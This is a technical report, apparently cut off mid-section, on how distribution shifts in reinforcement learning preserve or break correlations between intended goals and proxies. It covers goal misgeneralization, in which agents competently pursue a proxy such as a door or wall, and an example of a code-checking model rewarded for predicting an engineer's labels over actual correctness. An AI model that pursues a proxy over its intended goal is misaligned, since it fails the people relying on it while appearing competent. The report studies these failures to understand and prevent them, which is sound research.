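# Interpolation, extrapolation and new combinations: which shifts a correlation between goal and proxy survives in reinforcement learning

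## Contexts, context factors and the kinds of shift between training and test

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Researchers have applied it to video games, robot arms and traffic control, and for most of the field's history they tested agents in the same environment where they had trained. But in practical use, a robot that learned to drive in a simulator has to cope with floors, loads and rooms that the simulator never produced, often without further training.

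An agent's behavior in a new situation depends on what it learned in training. Suppose that the rewarded object was always in the same kind of place during training. An agent that heads for that place then earns exactly as much reward as one that heads for the object. The place is a proxy for the goal. Some changes of situation preserve the correlation between place and object while others break it, so we need a precise way to describe these changes.

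In an invented example, a wheeled robot in a simulator starts somewhere in a room and receives a reward of 1 when it reaches a charging mat. Between runs, the simulator may change the floor friction, the strength of gravity, the number of boxes in the way, and the mat's pattern and position.

### One task and a family of tasks

The standard model of a single task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (where the robot and the boxes are), a set of actions (turn, drive forward), a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy assigns probabilities to the actions in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the total reward over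 an episode. Training is a search for a policy with a high expected return.

One MDP describes one room with one floor. To describe a collection of rooms, *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a contextual Markov decision process (CMDP), a family of decision problems indexed by a context. The context is whatever stays the same for an entire episode and determines which version of the task the agent faces. The full state is a pair (s, c), where s is the ordinary state and c is the context. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws c from a distribution p(c) and then a starting state from p(s | c). The transition function keeps the context fixed during the episode by giving probability zero to any move that changes c. For any fixed c, the CMDP reduces to an ordinary MDP.

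A context can affect several parts of the problem. Moving the boxes changes the starting state, different friction or gravity changes the dynamics (the transition function), and a new pattern on the mat changes what the robot's camera records. If the context also changes the reward, the policy usually needs some indication of the current goal, because otherwise no single policy could do well in every context. Among the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the state, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. The agent may or may not observe the context directly.

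Some definitions let the context change during an episode. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualize Me*, allow for slow drift, such as the change in friction as a robot's joints wear. A later proposal, *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), separates factors that the environment imposes from factors that the agent's actions drive, and lets the second kind change within an episode. The advantage of the strict definition, which keeps the context constant, is that each episode belongs to exactly one context, so each test episode has exactly one relation to the training set.

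A test of generalisation needs two sets of contexts, one for training and one for testing. Kirk and colleagues call the resulting problem zero-shot policy transfer. A training algorithm gets a budget of experience in the training contexts and has to produce a policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[G(π, c)], with c drawn from the test contexts,

where G(π, c) is the expected return of π in context c. "Zero-shot" rules out further training on the test contexts. It leaves room for adaptation inside an episode: a policy with a memory can register that the wheels are slipping and brake earlier. Many researchers also report the generalisation gap, the return in the training contexts minus the return in the test contexts. On its own that figure is weak evidence, because a policy that acts at random does badly in both and so has a gap near zero.

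### Factors, ranges and links

A context usually has parts that can vary separately, called context factors. Friction is a continuous factor. The number of boxes is discrete but ordered, since four lies between three and five. The pattern on the mat (striped, dotted or plain) is unordered, because no pattern lies between two others. Kirk and colleagues call ordered factors "ordinal" and unordered ones "cardinal", but "unordered" is clearer because cardinal numbers count things. The type of factor matters because "between" and "beyond" only have meaning for ordered factors.

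An in-distribution test, the mildest kind, draws its contexts from the same distribution as the training contexts, such as new rooms from the same generator. An interpolation test uses contexts within the region that training covered, including values between those that the simulator happened to sample. The two often coincide, and *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) treats them as one category. They differ when training leaves a gap. If the robot practised on floors with friction from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.9 to 1, then testing it on a floor with friction 0.75 is interpolation, even though the training distribution never produces that value.

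In an extrapolation test, at least one factor takes a value outside those seen in training. The floor may be more slippery than any practice floor, or the room may hold nine boxes where training stopped at five. Papers use different names depending on how many factors lie outside. If a robot faces unfamiliar friction under familiar gravity, Kirk and colleagues would call that extrapolation along a single factor. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) puts the same case in a "Mixed" regime. Like *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it reserves the plain word "extrapolation" for contexts whose values all lie outside the training limits. Benjamins and colleagues speak of interpolation if at least part of the context lies within the training distribution. A reader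 comparing two reported "extrapolation" scores therefore needs to know how many factors lay outside the training values in each test.

A new combination falls between these cases. It is a test context whose factor values each occurred in training but never together. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation, and their account of how it arises matters for proxies. If the designers choose a range for each factor independently, any value of one factor can occur with any value of another. To rule out some combinations, they have to link the factors, deliberately or by oversight, so that the value of one depends on the value of another throughout training. If the mat is beside the door in every training room, for example, the robot will meet both doors and mats at the north and south ends, but never a northern door with a southern mat. Such a link excludes combinations however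 long training goes on, though a small sample of contexts can also miss some by chance.

Tests of this sort have a longer history in the study of language. Kirk and colleagues borrow terms from work by Hupkes and others on compositional generalisation. Tests on new combinations measure systematicity, the ability to recombine known parts and rules. Tests of extrapolation along continuous or ordered factors measure productivity, the ability to go beyond the lengths or amounts seen in training. An agent that has learned to stack blocks shows systematicity when it builds a new arrangement and productivity when it builds a taller tower. Extrapolation on an unordered factor fits neither term well. In Kirk and colleagues' example, a block in a new colour tests substitutivity, the ability to treat a replacement as equivalent.

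*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) gives an example of a systematicity test in language. A model learns to translate "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" into sequences of commands, and then has to translate "jump twice and turn left". Each piece and each rule for joining pieces is familiar, but the training and test sets share no complete type of composition.

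### Friction and gravity: where the convex hull goes wrong

Kirk and colleagues give an example with two continuous factors, friction f and gravity g. In some training contexts, f ranges from 0.5 to 1 while g stays at 1. In the others, g ranges from 0.5 to 1 while f stays at 1. Plotted with f and g as axes, the training set forms two sides of a square that meet at the corner (1, 1), so no training context combines low friction with low gravity.

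They define combinatorial interpolation using the convex hull of the training set, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains it. Contexts inside the hull but outside the training set are new combinations, and contexts outside the hull count as extrapolation. Their examples of new combinations are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9).

The examples do not fit the definition. The two training segments run from (0.5, 1) to (1, 1) and from (1, 1) to (1, 0.5). Their convex hull is the triangle with corners at those three points, and its long side lies on the line f + g = 1.5. A context is in the hull when f and g are both at most 1 and their sum is at least 1.5. The sum is 1 for (0.5, 0.5) and 1.4 for (0.5, 0.9), so both points lie outside the hull and are extrapolation under the definition as written. The version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* has the same wording and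 numbers as the preprint, and Benjamins and colleagues repeat the hull definition in their own experiments.

The caption to the survey's diagram describes combinatorial interpolation as factors taking values "seen during training independently, but in unseen combinations". This matches the examples, so this report uses it as the definition. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024), a paper about image classifiers and similar models, has a formal counterpart. It takes every possible combination of the values that each factor has in training (the Cartesian product), and the new combinations are those that did not appear in training. For a continuous factor, any value within the range covered in training must count as "seen", since no finite sample includes every number.

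| Friction, gravity | Inside the triangle? | By the convex hull | By "each value seen, combination unseen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | yes, on a training segment | interpolation | interpolation |
| (0.8, 0.8) | yes | new combination | new combination |
| (0.5, 0.9) | no | extrapolation | new combination |
| (0.5, 0.5) | no | extrapolation | new combination |
| (0.2, 0.5) | no | extrapolation | extrapolation on one factor |
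| (1.1, 1.5) | no | extrapolation | extrapolation on both factors |

The triangle covers exactly half of the square, so using the hull would reclassify half of the unseen combinations as extrapolation, including the context furthest from the usual pairing of the two factors. The hull is also of no use for unordered factors, for which Kirk and colleagues have to stipulate that it contains only the sampled values.

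Other papers use the opposite name, extrapolation, for the same situation. *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* (2023) uses "combinatorial extrapolation" for the case where training includes each feature's values separately but not all their pairings. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) also uses the heading "Combinatorial and Compositional Extrapolation". The phrase "new combination" is neutral between the two names.

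Under any definition, the category of a test depends on which quantities count as the factors. In the earlier example, the mat always lay beside the door in training, and a test could move it to the opposite wall. If the factors are the positions of the door and the mat, both values are familiar and only their combination is new. If the factor is instead the distance from door to mat, training contains a single value, roughly zero, so the test is extrapolation. The natural choice of factors is the quantities that the builders of an environment can set directly, though other choices are sometimes defensible.

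### Which tests are harder

Kirk and colleagues also roughly rank these tests by difficulty. More training contexts make a test easier, and even a little extra variety can help, whereas more practice in the same contexts helps only up to a point. Each additional factor that requires extrapolation or appears in a new combination makes the test harder. A wide training range for a factor makes the test easier. For example, a robot that has trained with one to five boxes is more likely to cope with nine than a robot that has trained only with three.

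The difficulty of a shift also depends on the type of factor. Following a study by Ke and others, they rank interpolation along an ordered factor as probably the easiest. Interpolation along an unordered factor, which can only mean a familiar value in a new combination with other factors, is harder. Extrapolation along an ordered factor is harder still, and extrapolation along an unordered factor is the hardest. They doubt that standard methods will succeed at extrapolation, because training gives no reason to expect correct behaviour at values that never occurred. Success would require something more, such as prior knowledge from related environments or adaptation during the episode.

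In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) varied physical parameters in six simulated control tasks. They trained agents with each parameter drawn from an interval around its default value, then tested some of the agents with every parameter outside its interval. Agents trained with ordinary algorithms interpolated fairly well, but extrapolation was harder. Because all the parameters were outside their intervals at once, the comparison does not isolate the harm done by a single unfamiliar factor.

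Benjamins and colleagues came closer to the survey's scheme with CartPole, a task where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They varied the length of the pole and the update interval, which governs how finely the agent can react. They trained on sets of contexts of three different shapes, from a full rectangle down to a set in which each factor kept a single value while the other varied. They sampled 1,000 contexts each for training and testing and repeated the runs with ten random seeds. Agents trained on the full rectangle did reasonably well inside it and in a fair part of the surrounding area. No agent was reliable on new combinations, whether or not it received the context as an input. Agents that received the context handled long update intervals better than agents that did not, and this advantage was clearest after training on the narrowest set, where the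 researchers had expected the least generalisation. This result ran against the expected order, which is therefore only a good first guess.

It is also an ordering of expected return, which does not show what goal the agent is pursuing. The robot's return is zero whether it drives smoothly to the door and leaves the mat untouched at the other end of the room, or heads for the mat and skids into a wall. A harder test is also not necessarily more likely to break the correlation between goal and proxy. Gravity stronger than any in training is extrapolation and may well upset the robot's driving, but the mat still lies beside the door. Moving the mat to a familiar spot away from the familiar door is only a new combination, yet it separates the two completely.

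### Contexts that are only a random seed

Many environments have no named factors to set. Instead, a program builds each level from a random seed, a number that determines every choice the program makes. Kirk and colleagues found this method, called procedural generation, in 21 of their 55 environments. The best-known example is Procgen, a suite of 16 arcade-style games from OpenAI. Researchers usually train an agent on 200 levels and test it on the full range of levels.

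The seed is a context in the formal sense, since it stays the same for an episode and determines the level. But level 57 is not between levels 56 and 58 in any way that affects play. As Benjamins and colleagues put it, the seed carries no semantic information about the level it produces. Seeds therefore have no meaningful range to interpolate within or extrapolate beyond, and no separate values to recombine. A researcher can vary only the number of training seeds. A new level might contain an arrangement of obstacles that none of the 200 training levels had, but checking would require taking the generator apart or labelling the levels by hand. Without that work, a researcher can safely report only that the test levels came from the same generator.

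*C-Procgen* (2023) removes part of the difficulty by giving all 16 games adjustable parameters. Researchers can also rebuild one feature of a game themselves and let the seed determine the rest. The test can then be classified by how that feature shifts, while the rest of the level stays in-distribution.

In some older work, "interpolation" and "extrapolation" apply to states rather than contexts. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) sorts the states of one environment by whether an agent could reach them. Interpolation is good performance in states that the agent could reach but does not reach under its own policy. Extrapolation is good performance in legitimate states that no policy could reach from the start. One example uses Amidar, a game in which the player earns reward by tracing the lines of a grid. An episode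 began with one line segment already filled in, a position the agent could not have seen before. The agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude, even though the level was, if anything, closer to completion than usual. In terms of contexts, the filled segment would be a changed starting state, and whether it counted as extrapolation would depend on which segments had been filled at the start of training episodes.

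### Intended goals, proxy goals and two kinds of failure

Kirk and colleagues do not discuss proxies, and researchers who experiment on proxies rarely use these categories. The categories assigned to experiments below are interpretations of their set-ups, not claims by the experimenters.

The intended goal is the objective that the training reward expresses, which for the robot is to reach the mat. A proxy goal is a different objective that requires the same, or nearly the same, behaviour in the training contexts, such as driving to the door. In the video game CoinRun, when the coin is always at the end of the level, running to the end is a proxy for getting the coin. In both cases the reward correctly expresses what the designers want, and the problem arises because the intended goal and the proxy happened to be correlated during training.

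Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that is trained to maximise a reward R and then moved to an environment that differs from training. The agent gets little reward there because it still acts capably but appears to optimise some other reward R′. They call R the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective.

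To make "acting capably" precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes. In the first, the path comes from something optimising a reward function, and p_agt(τ) is the path's probability averaged over possible reward functions. In the second, the path comes from an arbitrary policy, and p_dev(τ) is its probability averaged over such policies. The policy shows goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ). They calculated these probabilities only for a small gridworld. For their video games, they proposed a plausible behavioural objective and checked whether the agent's behaviour fitted it.

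Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define the term without the formalism of reinforcement learning. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, far less than learning from scratch, would make it perform the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model has the capabilities for the intended goal in the test setting, but its behaviour there is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. Capability and consistency are both defined by behaviour, so neither requires the network to represent the goal internally.

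In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent no longer acts competently towards any goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional landscape. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. Its return was poor, and no sensible objective would explain the path it took.

The two definitions can conflict. For example, the charging mat could be on a low ramp that this robot cannot climb, even after brief tuning, though a robot trained on ramps could. The robot drives to the door and stops. Its reward is low and its path looks purposeful, so by the definition of Langosco and colleagues this is goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues would count it as a capability failure, because the robot could not have carried out the intended goal in that room whatever it was heading for. Their extra condition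 matters most under extrapolation, where an unfamiliar ramp, load or floor can leave the robot without a needed ability in the same test that separates the proxy from the goal.

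## What has to be true for a proxy to keep agreeing with the goal

Suppose someone moves the trained robot to a new room. The room's layout determines whether the charging mat is still beside the door, while the robot's policy determines whether it heads for the mat or the door. If the mat is still beside the door, either policy earns the full reward, so a perfect score is no evidence that the robot learned the intended goal. If the mat is somewhere else, the two policies lead to different places, and the score shows which one the robot learned, as long as it can still drive competently.

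We can often answer the question about the room before training any agent, because we only need to compare the best policies for two reward functions. The answer to the question about the policy also depends on the learning algorithm and the network.

### Distinguishing contexts and regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define exactly when a goal and a proxy agree. A context is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy there is also optimal for the intended goal. It is distinguishing if at least one of those policies is suboptimal for the goal.

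The regret of a policy π in a context c is the return that it forgoes there:

regret(π, c) = max over π′ of G(π′, c) − G(π, c),

where G is the expected return under the intended reward. Let r(c) be the largest regret of any policy that is optimal for the proxy in c. Then r(c) is zero exactly when the context is non-distinguishing, and otherwise it measures how much the disagreement can cost. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a context C-distinguishing if some proxy-optimal policy falls more than C short of the best possible return, which in this notation means r(c) > C.

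The definition treats goal and proxy differently. Suppose the robot earns its reward by reaching the mat at any speed, while the proxy is to reach the door beside it as quickly as possible. Many policies that are optimal for the goal are slow, so they do badly on the proxy. But every policy that is optimal for the proxy also earns the reward, so the context is non-distinguishing. This is the direction that matters for training, because the reward can only discourage pursuing the proxy in contexts where doing so loses reward.

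The paper calls these contexts "possibly distinguishing" because one proxy-optimal policy that does badly on the goal is enough. In the extreme case of a proxy that rewards everything equally, every policy is optimal for the proxy, including standing still, so almost every context is distinguishing. But moving the goal away from the proxy does not always create a distinguishing context. If the mat lies on the only route to the door, a robot heading for the door will still drive over it.

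Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume in their main results that the policy observes the context, so a single policy can be optimal in every context. A robot whose camera could not see the mat might have some regret no matter which goal it had learned.

The bounds and counterexamples that follow are elementary calculations with these definitions, not results from the literature.

### Tests on the same or a similar distribution

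Let α be the probability that a training context is distinguishing, and β the same probability for a test context. Suppose that no context is more than B times as likely in the test as in training. Adding up the test probabilities of all the distinguishing contexts then gives

β ≤ Bα.

If the test uses the training distribution, B is 1 and the two shares are equal. If the mat is away from the door in 1% of training rooms, and no room is more than three times as likely in the test as in training, then the mat is away from the door in at most 3% of test rooms. When returns lie between 0 and 1, the expected regret of a proxy-optimal policy is also at most Bα, because the policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing contexts and at most 1 in the others.

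Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a move from a lower share α to a higher share β a "proxy-distinguishing distribution shift", and they focus mainly on α near 0 and β near 1. Under the bound, the share can rise from 1% to 90% only if some context becomes at least 90 times as likely. For the share to rise from zero, the test must include contexts that training never produces, so no finite B exists.

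In practice nobody knows α exactly. Suppose an engineer draws n contexts at random from the training distribution and finds that the goal and the proxy agree in all of them. The probability of that result is (1 − α)^n, which equals 0.05 when α ≈ 3/n, because −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. So the engineer can be 95% confident that the share of distinguishing contexts is below 3/n. Researchers usually train a Procgen agent on 200 levels, which would give a bound of 1.5%.

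This figure applies to a proxy that the engineer named before looking at the levels. A learning algorithm has many possible proxies open to it, and some may match the goal in all 200 levels by luck. With m candidates, the probability that any candidate with a disagreement share above ε passes all n checks is at most m(1 − ε)^n, which is less than m·e^(−εn). Setting this last expression to 0.05 gives

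ε = ln(m/0.05)/n.

For 1,000 candidates and 200 levels, ε is about 5%. With a million candidates it rises only to about 8.4%, because ε depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. The list of candidates has to be fixed in advance, because otherwise someone could write a proxy to fit any training set perfectly, such as "go to the coin in these 200 levels and to the left-hand wall in all others".

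All these figures also assume that the test levels come from the same generator as the training levels. If that generator always puts the coin beside the end wall, α is exactly zero, and another million levels from it would give no information about levels from a generator that puts the coin elsewhere.

### Gaps between trained values

In an earlier example, the robot practised on floors with friction from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.9 to 1. Predicting its behaviour at 0.75 requires interpolation, but the bound with B does not apply there because training never produces that value. To conclude anything about the gap, we must assume something about how fast r(c) can change from one context to the next.

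Suppose that r(c) changes by at most L per unit of distance between contexts, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition. If r is zero in every training context, then

r(c) ≤ L × (distance from c to the nearest training context).

Friction of 0.75 is 0.15 away from the nearest trained value. If L is 0.2, the regret there is at most 0.03. Training on more closely spaced values tightens the bound, but the number of contexts needed rises quickly with the number of factors. Ten values for each of five factors make 100,000 contexts.

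The assumption is reasonable when the reward is graded. Suppose the robot's reward is 1 minus its final distance from the mat in metres. If someone slides the mat 10 centimetres away from the door, a robot that stops at the door loses 0.1.

When the reward is all or nothing, moving a single object can violate the assumption. Suppose the mat lies halfway along the straight line from the robot's starting point to the door, and the proxy is to reach the door as quickly as possible. A box much wider than the mat stands two metres to the left of the line in half of the training rooms and two metres to the right in the other half. In all of these rooms, the quickest route to the door runs straight over the mat, so a robot that pursues the proxy earns the full reward. If the box instead stands on the line, just in front of the mat, the quickest route bends around the box and misses the mat, and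 the regret is 1. This is an interpolation test, because the box is midway between two trained positions. Somewhere between those positions, a tiny movement of the box changes the regret from 0 to 1, and no value of L is large enough to allow that jump.

### Factors that never varied together

The survey's friction and gravity example shows what can go wrong with new combinations. In training, either friction f ranges from 0.5 to 1 while gravity g stays at 1, or the reverse. Suppose that the regret of pursuing the proxy is

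r(f, g) = k(1 − f)(1 − g),

for some positive number k. In every training context at least one of the brackets is zero, so the regret is zero throughout training. At (0.5, 0.5) it is 0.25k. More training contexts of the same two types would never reveal this.

If the regret had been additive, with the form a(f) + b(g), it would have stayed at zero. Zero regret along the first set of training contexts means that a(f) is constant for f between 0.5 and 1, and zero regret along the second set means that b(g) is constant too. Their sum is then zero everywhere in the square. Any regret in a new combination therefore comes from an interaction between the factors.

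Braking is a physical example of such an interaction. On a level floor with friction coefficient f and gravity g, a robot that brakes as hard as it can from speed v slides v²/(2fg) before it stops. In units where v²/2 is 1, that distance is 1/(fg). The intended goal is to stop on a mat that stretches from 0.5 to 3 units past a painted line, and the proxy is to start braking at the line. In training, fg is always between 0.5 and 1, so the robot stops on the mat, 1 to 2 units past the line. Two new combinations give different results. At (0.5, 0.9), the robot slides about 2.2 units and still stops on the mat, but at (0.5, 0.5) it slides 4 units and overshoots. A robot that was trying to stop on the mat could have braked earlier.

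### Beyond the trained range

Extrapolation allows a simpler counterexample, with only one factor. Let t be a factor whose trained values go up to T, and let the regret of pursuing the proxy be

r(t) = max(0, t − T).

The regret is zero for every t up to T and then rises steadily. No observation below T can distinguish this case from one in which the regret stays at zero forever.

For example, a delivery robot with a basket that holds five parcels might earn a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers. The proxy is to deliver one basket, as full as possible. In rooms with one to five parcels, one basket holds every parcel, so a robot that pursues the proxy also earns the maximum reward. In a room with nine parcels, the same robot delivers five and stops, so its regret is 4.

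The Lipschitz bound still holds in this example, with L equal to 1 per parcel. But to use it, the engineer has to know that L stays the same in a region with no measurements. That knowledge must come from outside the training data, for example from understanding how the basket works.

### The trained range and the link between goal and proxy

Goal and proxy can still agree perfectly in a test outside the trained range. Let x be the position of a coin along a level and y the position of the end wall, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In training the coin is always at the wall, so x = y, and both values lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The intended goal is to reach the coin and the proxy is to reach the wall, so the two targets are |x − y| apart.

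At (0.95, 0.95), both values are new, so this is extrapolation on every factor, but the coin is still at the wall and the goals agree. Training included coins at 0.3 and walls at 0.7, so neither value is new at (0.3, 0.7), but the targets are 0.4 apart, two fifths of the scale.

Suppose we add a third factor, the brightness z of the background, which also equals y throughout training. Levels with a distant wall then always have a bright background.

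| Coin x, wall y, brightness z | Kind of test | Distance between the targets |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | within the training contexts | 0 |
| (0.95, 0.95, 0.95) | extrapolation on all three factors | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.7) | new combination | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.7, 0.7) | new combination | 0.4 |
| (0.7, 0.95, 0.95) | extrapolation on wall and brightness | 0.25 |

The link between goal and proxy can therefore hold or break whether or not each value lies within its trained range. A new combination of values threatens the agreement only if it breaks that link. A bright sky over a nearby wall may confuse the agent, but it does not move the coin away from the wall. In the braking example, the proxy worked in training because friction and gravity were never both low, so the agreement depended on the link between friction and gravity.

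If we treated the gap x − y as a factor, as with the mat and the door, the test at (0.3, 0.7) would count as extrapolation, but the targets would still be 0.4 apart.

Distance between the targets creates regret only when some optimal way of reaching the proxy misses the goal. For example, an agent that starts at the left and runs to a wall at 0.7 has to pass the coin at 0.3, and may touch it by accident.

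To predict whether a link will hold in new contexts, it helps to know what produced it in training. If a line of code places the coin at the end wall, the two will stay together in every level the code builds, however far away the wall is. If a designer instead set the two positions separately and happened to choose the same number each time, the training levels would look identical, but nothing would keep the coin and the wall together in test levels designed by someone else.

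### Finding out which goal an agent has

An observer who wants to know what a trained agent is pursuing has a similar problem. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes three reasons why behaviour may not identify the reward function. First, a constant reward function makes every behaviour optimal, so it can never be ruled out. Second, multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. Amin and Singh group these two under representational unidentifiability and regard the problem as largely superficial, like a choice between dollars and cents. The third reason, experimental unidentifiability, arises when two reward functions both explain what the agent did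 in the observed environment but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

In one example, an agent in a grid maze always takes a shortest path to a square labelled x. This behaviour could mean that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, also carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. When the experimenter rearranges the walls, the agent's new route shows that y is rewarding. In a further layout, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which gives information about the relative size of the two rewards.

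The mathematics behind this uses an earlier theorem by Ng and Russell. Suppose that there are finitely many states and that the vector R lists the reward for each. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(−1) R ≥ 0.

P_π and P_a are the transition probability matrices under the policy and under action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The product (I − γP_π)^(−1)R gives the long-run value of each state under the policy. The inequality means that, in every state, switching to action a would lead to next states that are no better on average. Every reward vector R that satisfies it could explain the behaviour. Observing the agent in a second environment adds another set of inequalities, and only the reward vectors that satisfy both sets remain.

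Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities can remove experimental unidentifiability almost completely. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose between staying in one state of a pair and moving to the other, which reveals which it prefers. One experiment can test all the pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between a remaining state for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds step by step to locate that state's reward. For d states and a permitted error of ε, on a scale where the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, the number of experiments grows in proportion to log(d/ε). With 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 experiments are enough.

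Amin and Singh also tested an experimenter who could only build walls. The simulated agent lived in 10-by-10 mazes, with a reward of 10 on one square, 1 on five others and 0 on the rest. They first tried to infer the rewards from one maze at a time, testing 100 random mazes and several settings of a standard method. Even for the best maze and setting, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5.

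Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where the observer cannot determine the reward function from the agent's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the rewards that the agent receives in training may not distinguish the intended goal from others that would earn the same rewards. Varied environments help with both problems, provided that the variation breaks the correlation between the possible goals. If every shortest path to x passed through y, even a hundred different mazes would not show the observer whether the agent was seeking y.

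The comparison is limited because the theorem assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment and that the experimenter observes its complete policy. A trained network is rarely optimal, and it may act on different goals in different contexts, so a few tests with a moved coin cannot give the same guarantee. Varied environments are still needed when a human helps the agent learn the reward. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) discusses this cooperative version of the problem, in which the human acts alongside the agent and can actively reduce its uncertainty about the reward. If the two only ever share one environment, the reward function remains unidentifiable.

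### What training leaves undecided

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment as a causal diagram that includes the agent's decisions and the objective that training rewards. A change of distribution is an intervention that alters how some of the variables behave. The paper defines goal-environment ambiguity between two objectives, U and Ũ, as the case where, under each training distribution, both have exactly the same set of optimal policies.

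Friedl and colleagues' definition of an ambiguous environment requires the goal and the proxy to have the same optimal policies. This is stricter than the definition of a non-distinguishing context, which only requires the proxy's optimal policies to be among the goal's. For the robot that may reach the mat at any speed, hurrying to the door beside the mat is one of many ways to satisfy the goal, so the context is non-distinguishing. But the environment is not ambiguous, because the goal has other optimal policies that are not optimal for the proxy.

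They then prove a lemma about objectives that diverge substantially, meaning that under some possible distribution every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very bad for U. If the training environment is ambiguous between two such objectives, and the training method may produce any agent that is optimal in training, then the method may produce one that misgeneralises. The proof uses an agent that optimises Ũ under every distribution. Its policies are also optimal for U under the training distributions, so the training method may produce it. Under the distribution where the objectives diverge, it competently pursues Ũ and does very badly on U.

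This argument uses only that policies optimal for Ũ in training are also optimal for U in training, not the reverse. So the lemma also holds under the weaker condition of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, and it covers any training set made up entirely of non-distinguishing contexts.

The lemma's other assumptions are also strong. Friedl and colleagues assume that agents are exactly optimal under every training distribution, and they model an agent as something that produces a suitable policy for whichever distribution it faces. Most importantly, the training method must not favour any optimal agent over another, but real training methods have biases. If a method strongly favoured policies that head for visible objects over policies that head for a place, it might never produce the misgeneralising agent, even though the training rewards would permit it. The lemma therefore shows that misgeneralisation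 is possible, but not how likely it is.

Langosco and colleagues also regard a suitable proxy as necessary but not sufficient for goal misgeneralization. They say the proxy must correlate with the goal in training but much less so in the test, and training must be varied enough for the agent's abilities to carry over to new situations. Which objective the agent then learns depends on the biases of the model and the training algorithm. They expect agents to prefer proxies that use simpler features than the intended goal, or that give more frequent feedback. Their analogy is human evolution, which selected for reproductive success but produced people who care about food and love.

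Including a few distinguishing contexts in training does not guarantee that the agent learns the intended goal either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α, the share of distinguishing contexts in training, is small enough, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can still be close to optimal in training. Raising α strengthens the incentive to learn the goal, but only if the designers can produce distinguishing contexts and give the correct reward in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume both.

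An example from Friedl and colleagues shows how the second assumption can fail. An AI system learns to predict whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. The engineer's labels are always right in training, so predicting whether the code is correct and predicting the engineer's label give the same answers. The answers differ when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. Such code would be a distinguishing context, and the developers could easily add it to the training set. But the same engineer would label it, so the system would get more reward for predicting the engineer's label, which is the proxy, than for predicting whether the code is correct.

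## Gravity and mass in control tasks: shifts that test ability

The calculations so far compared policies optimal for a goal with policies optimal for its proxy. On an unfamiliar floor, a trained agent may be optimal for neither, because it can no longer move properly. The experiments that apply the survey's categories most directly are about this problem. Researchers give a simulated body a fixed task, such as walking forward, and change gravity, mass or motor strength between episodes while keeping the reward function the same.

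Several of these experiments use CARL, a library of adjustable environments that Benjamins and colleagues built. Of its 145 context features, 99% affect the dynamics and only 4% affect the reward. The library is therefore much better suited to testing whether an agent can still do its task than to learning what the agent is trying to do.

### Walking, catching and balancing

*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* reports returns separately for training, interpolation and extrapolation. Each task has two context factors. In Walker, where a two-legged figure earns reward for moving forward, they are gravity and motor strength. The researchers drew 20 contexts for each of the three sets, ran ten episodes per context and repeated the training with ten random seeds.

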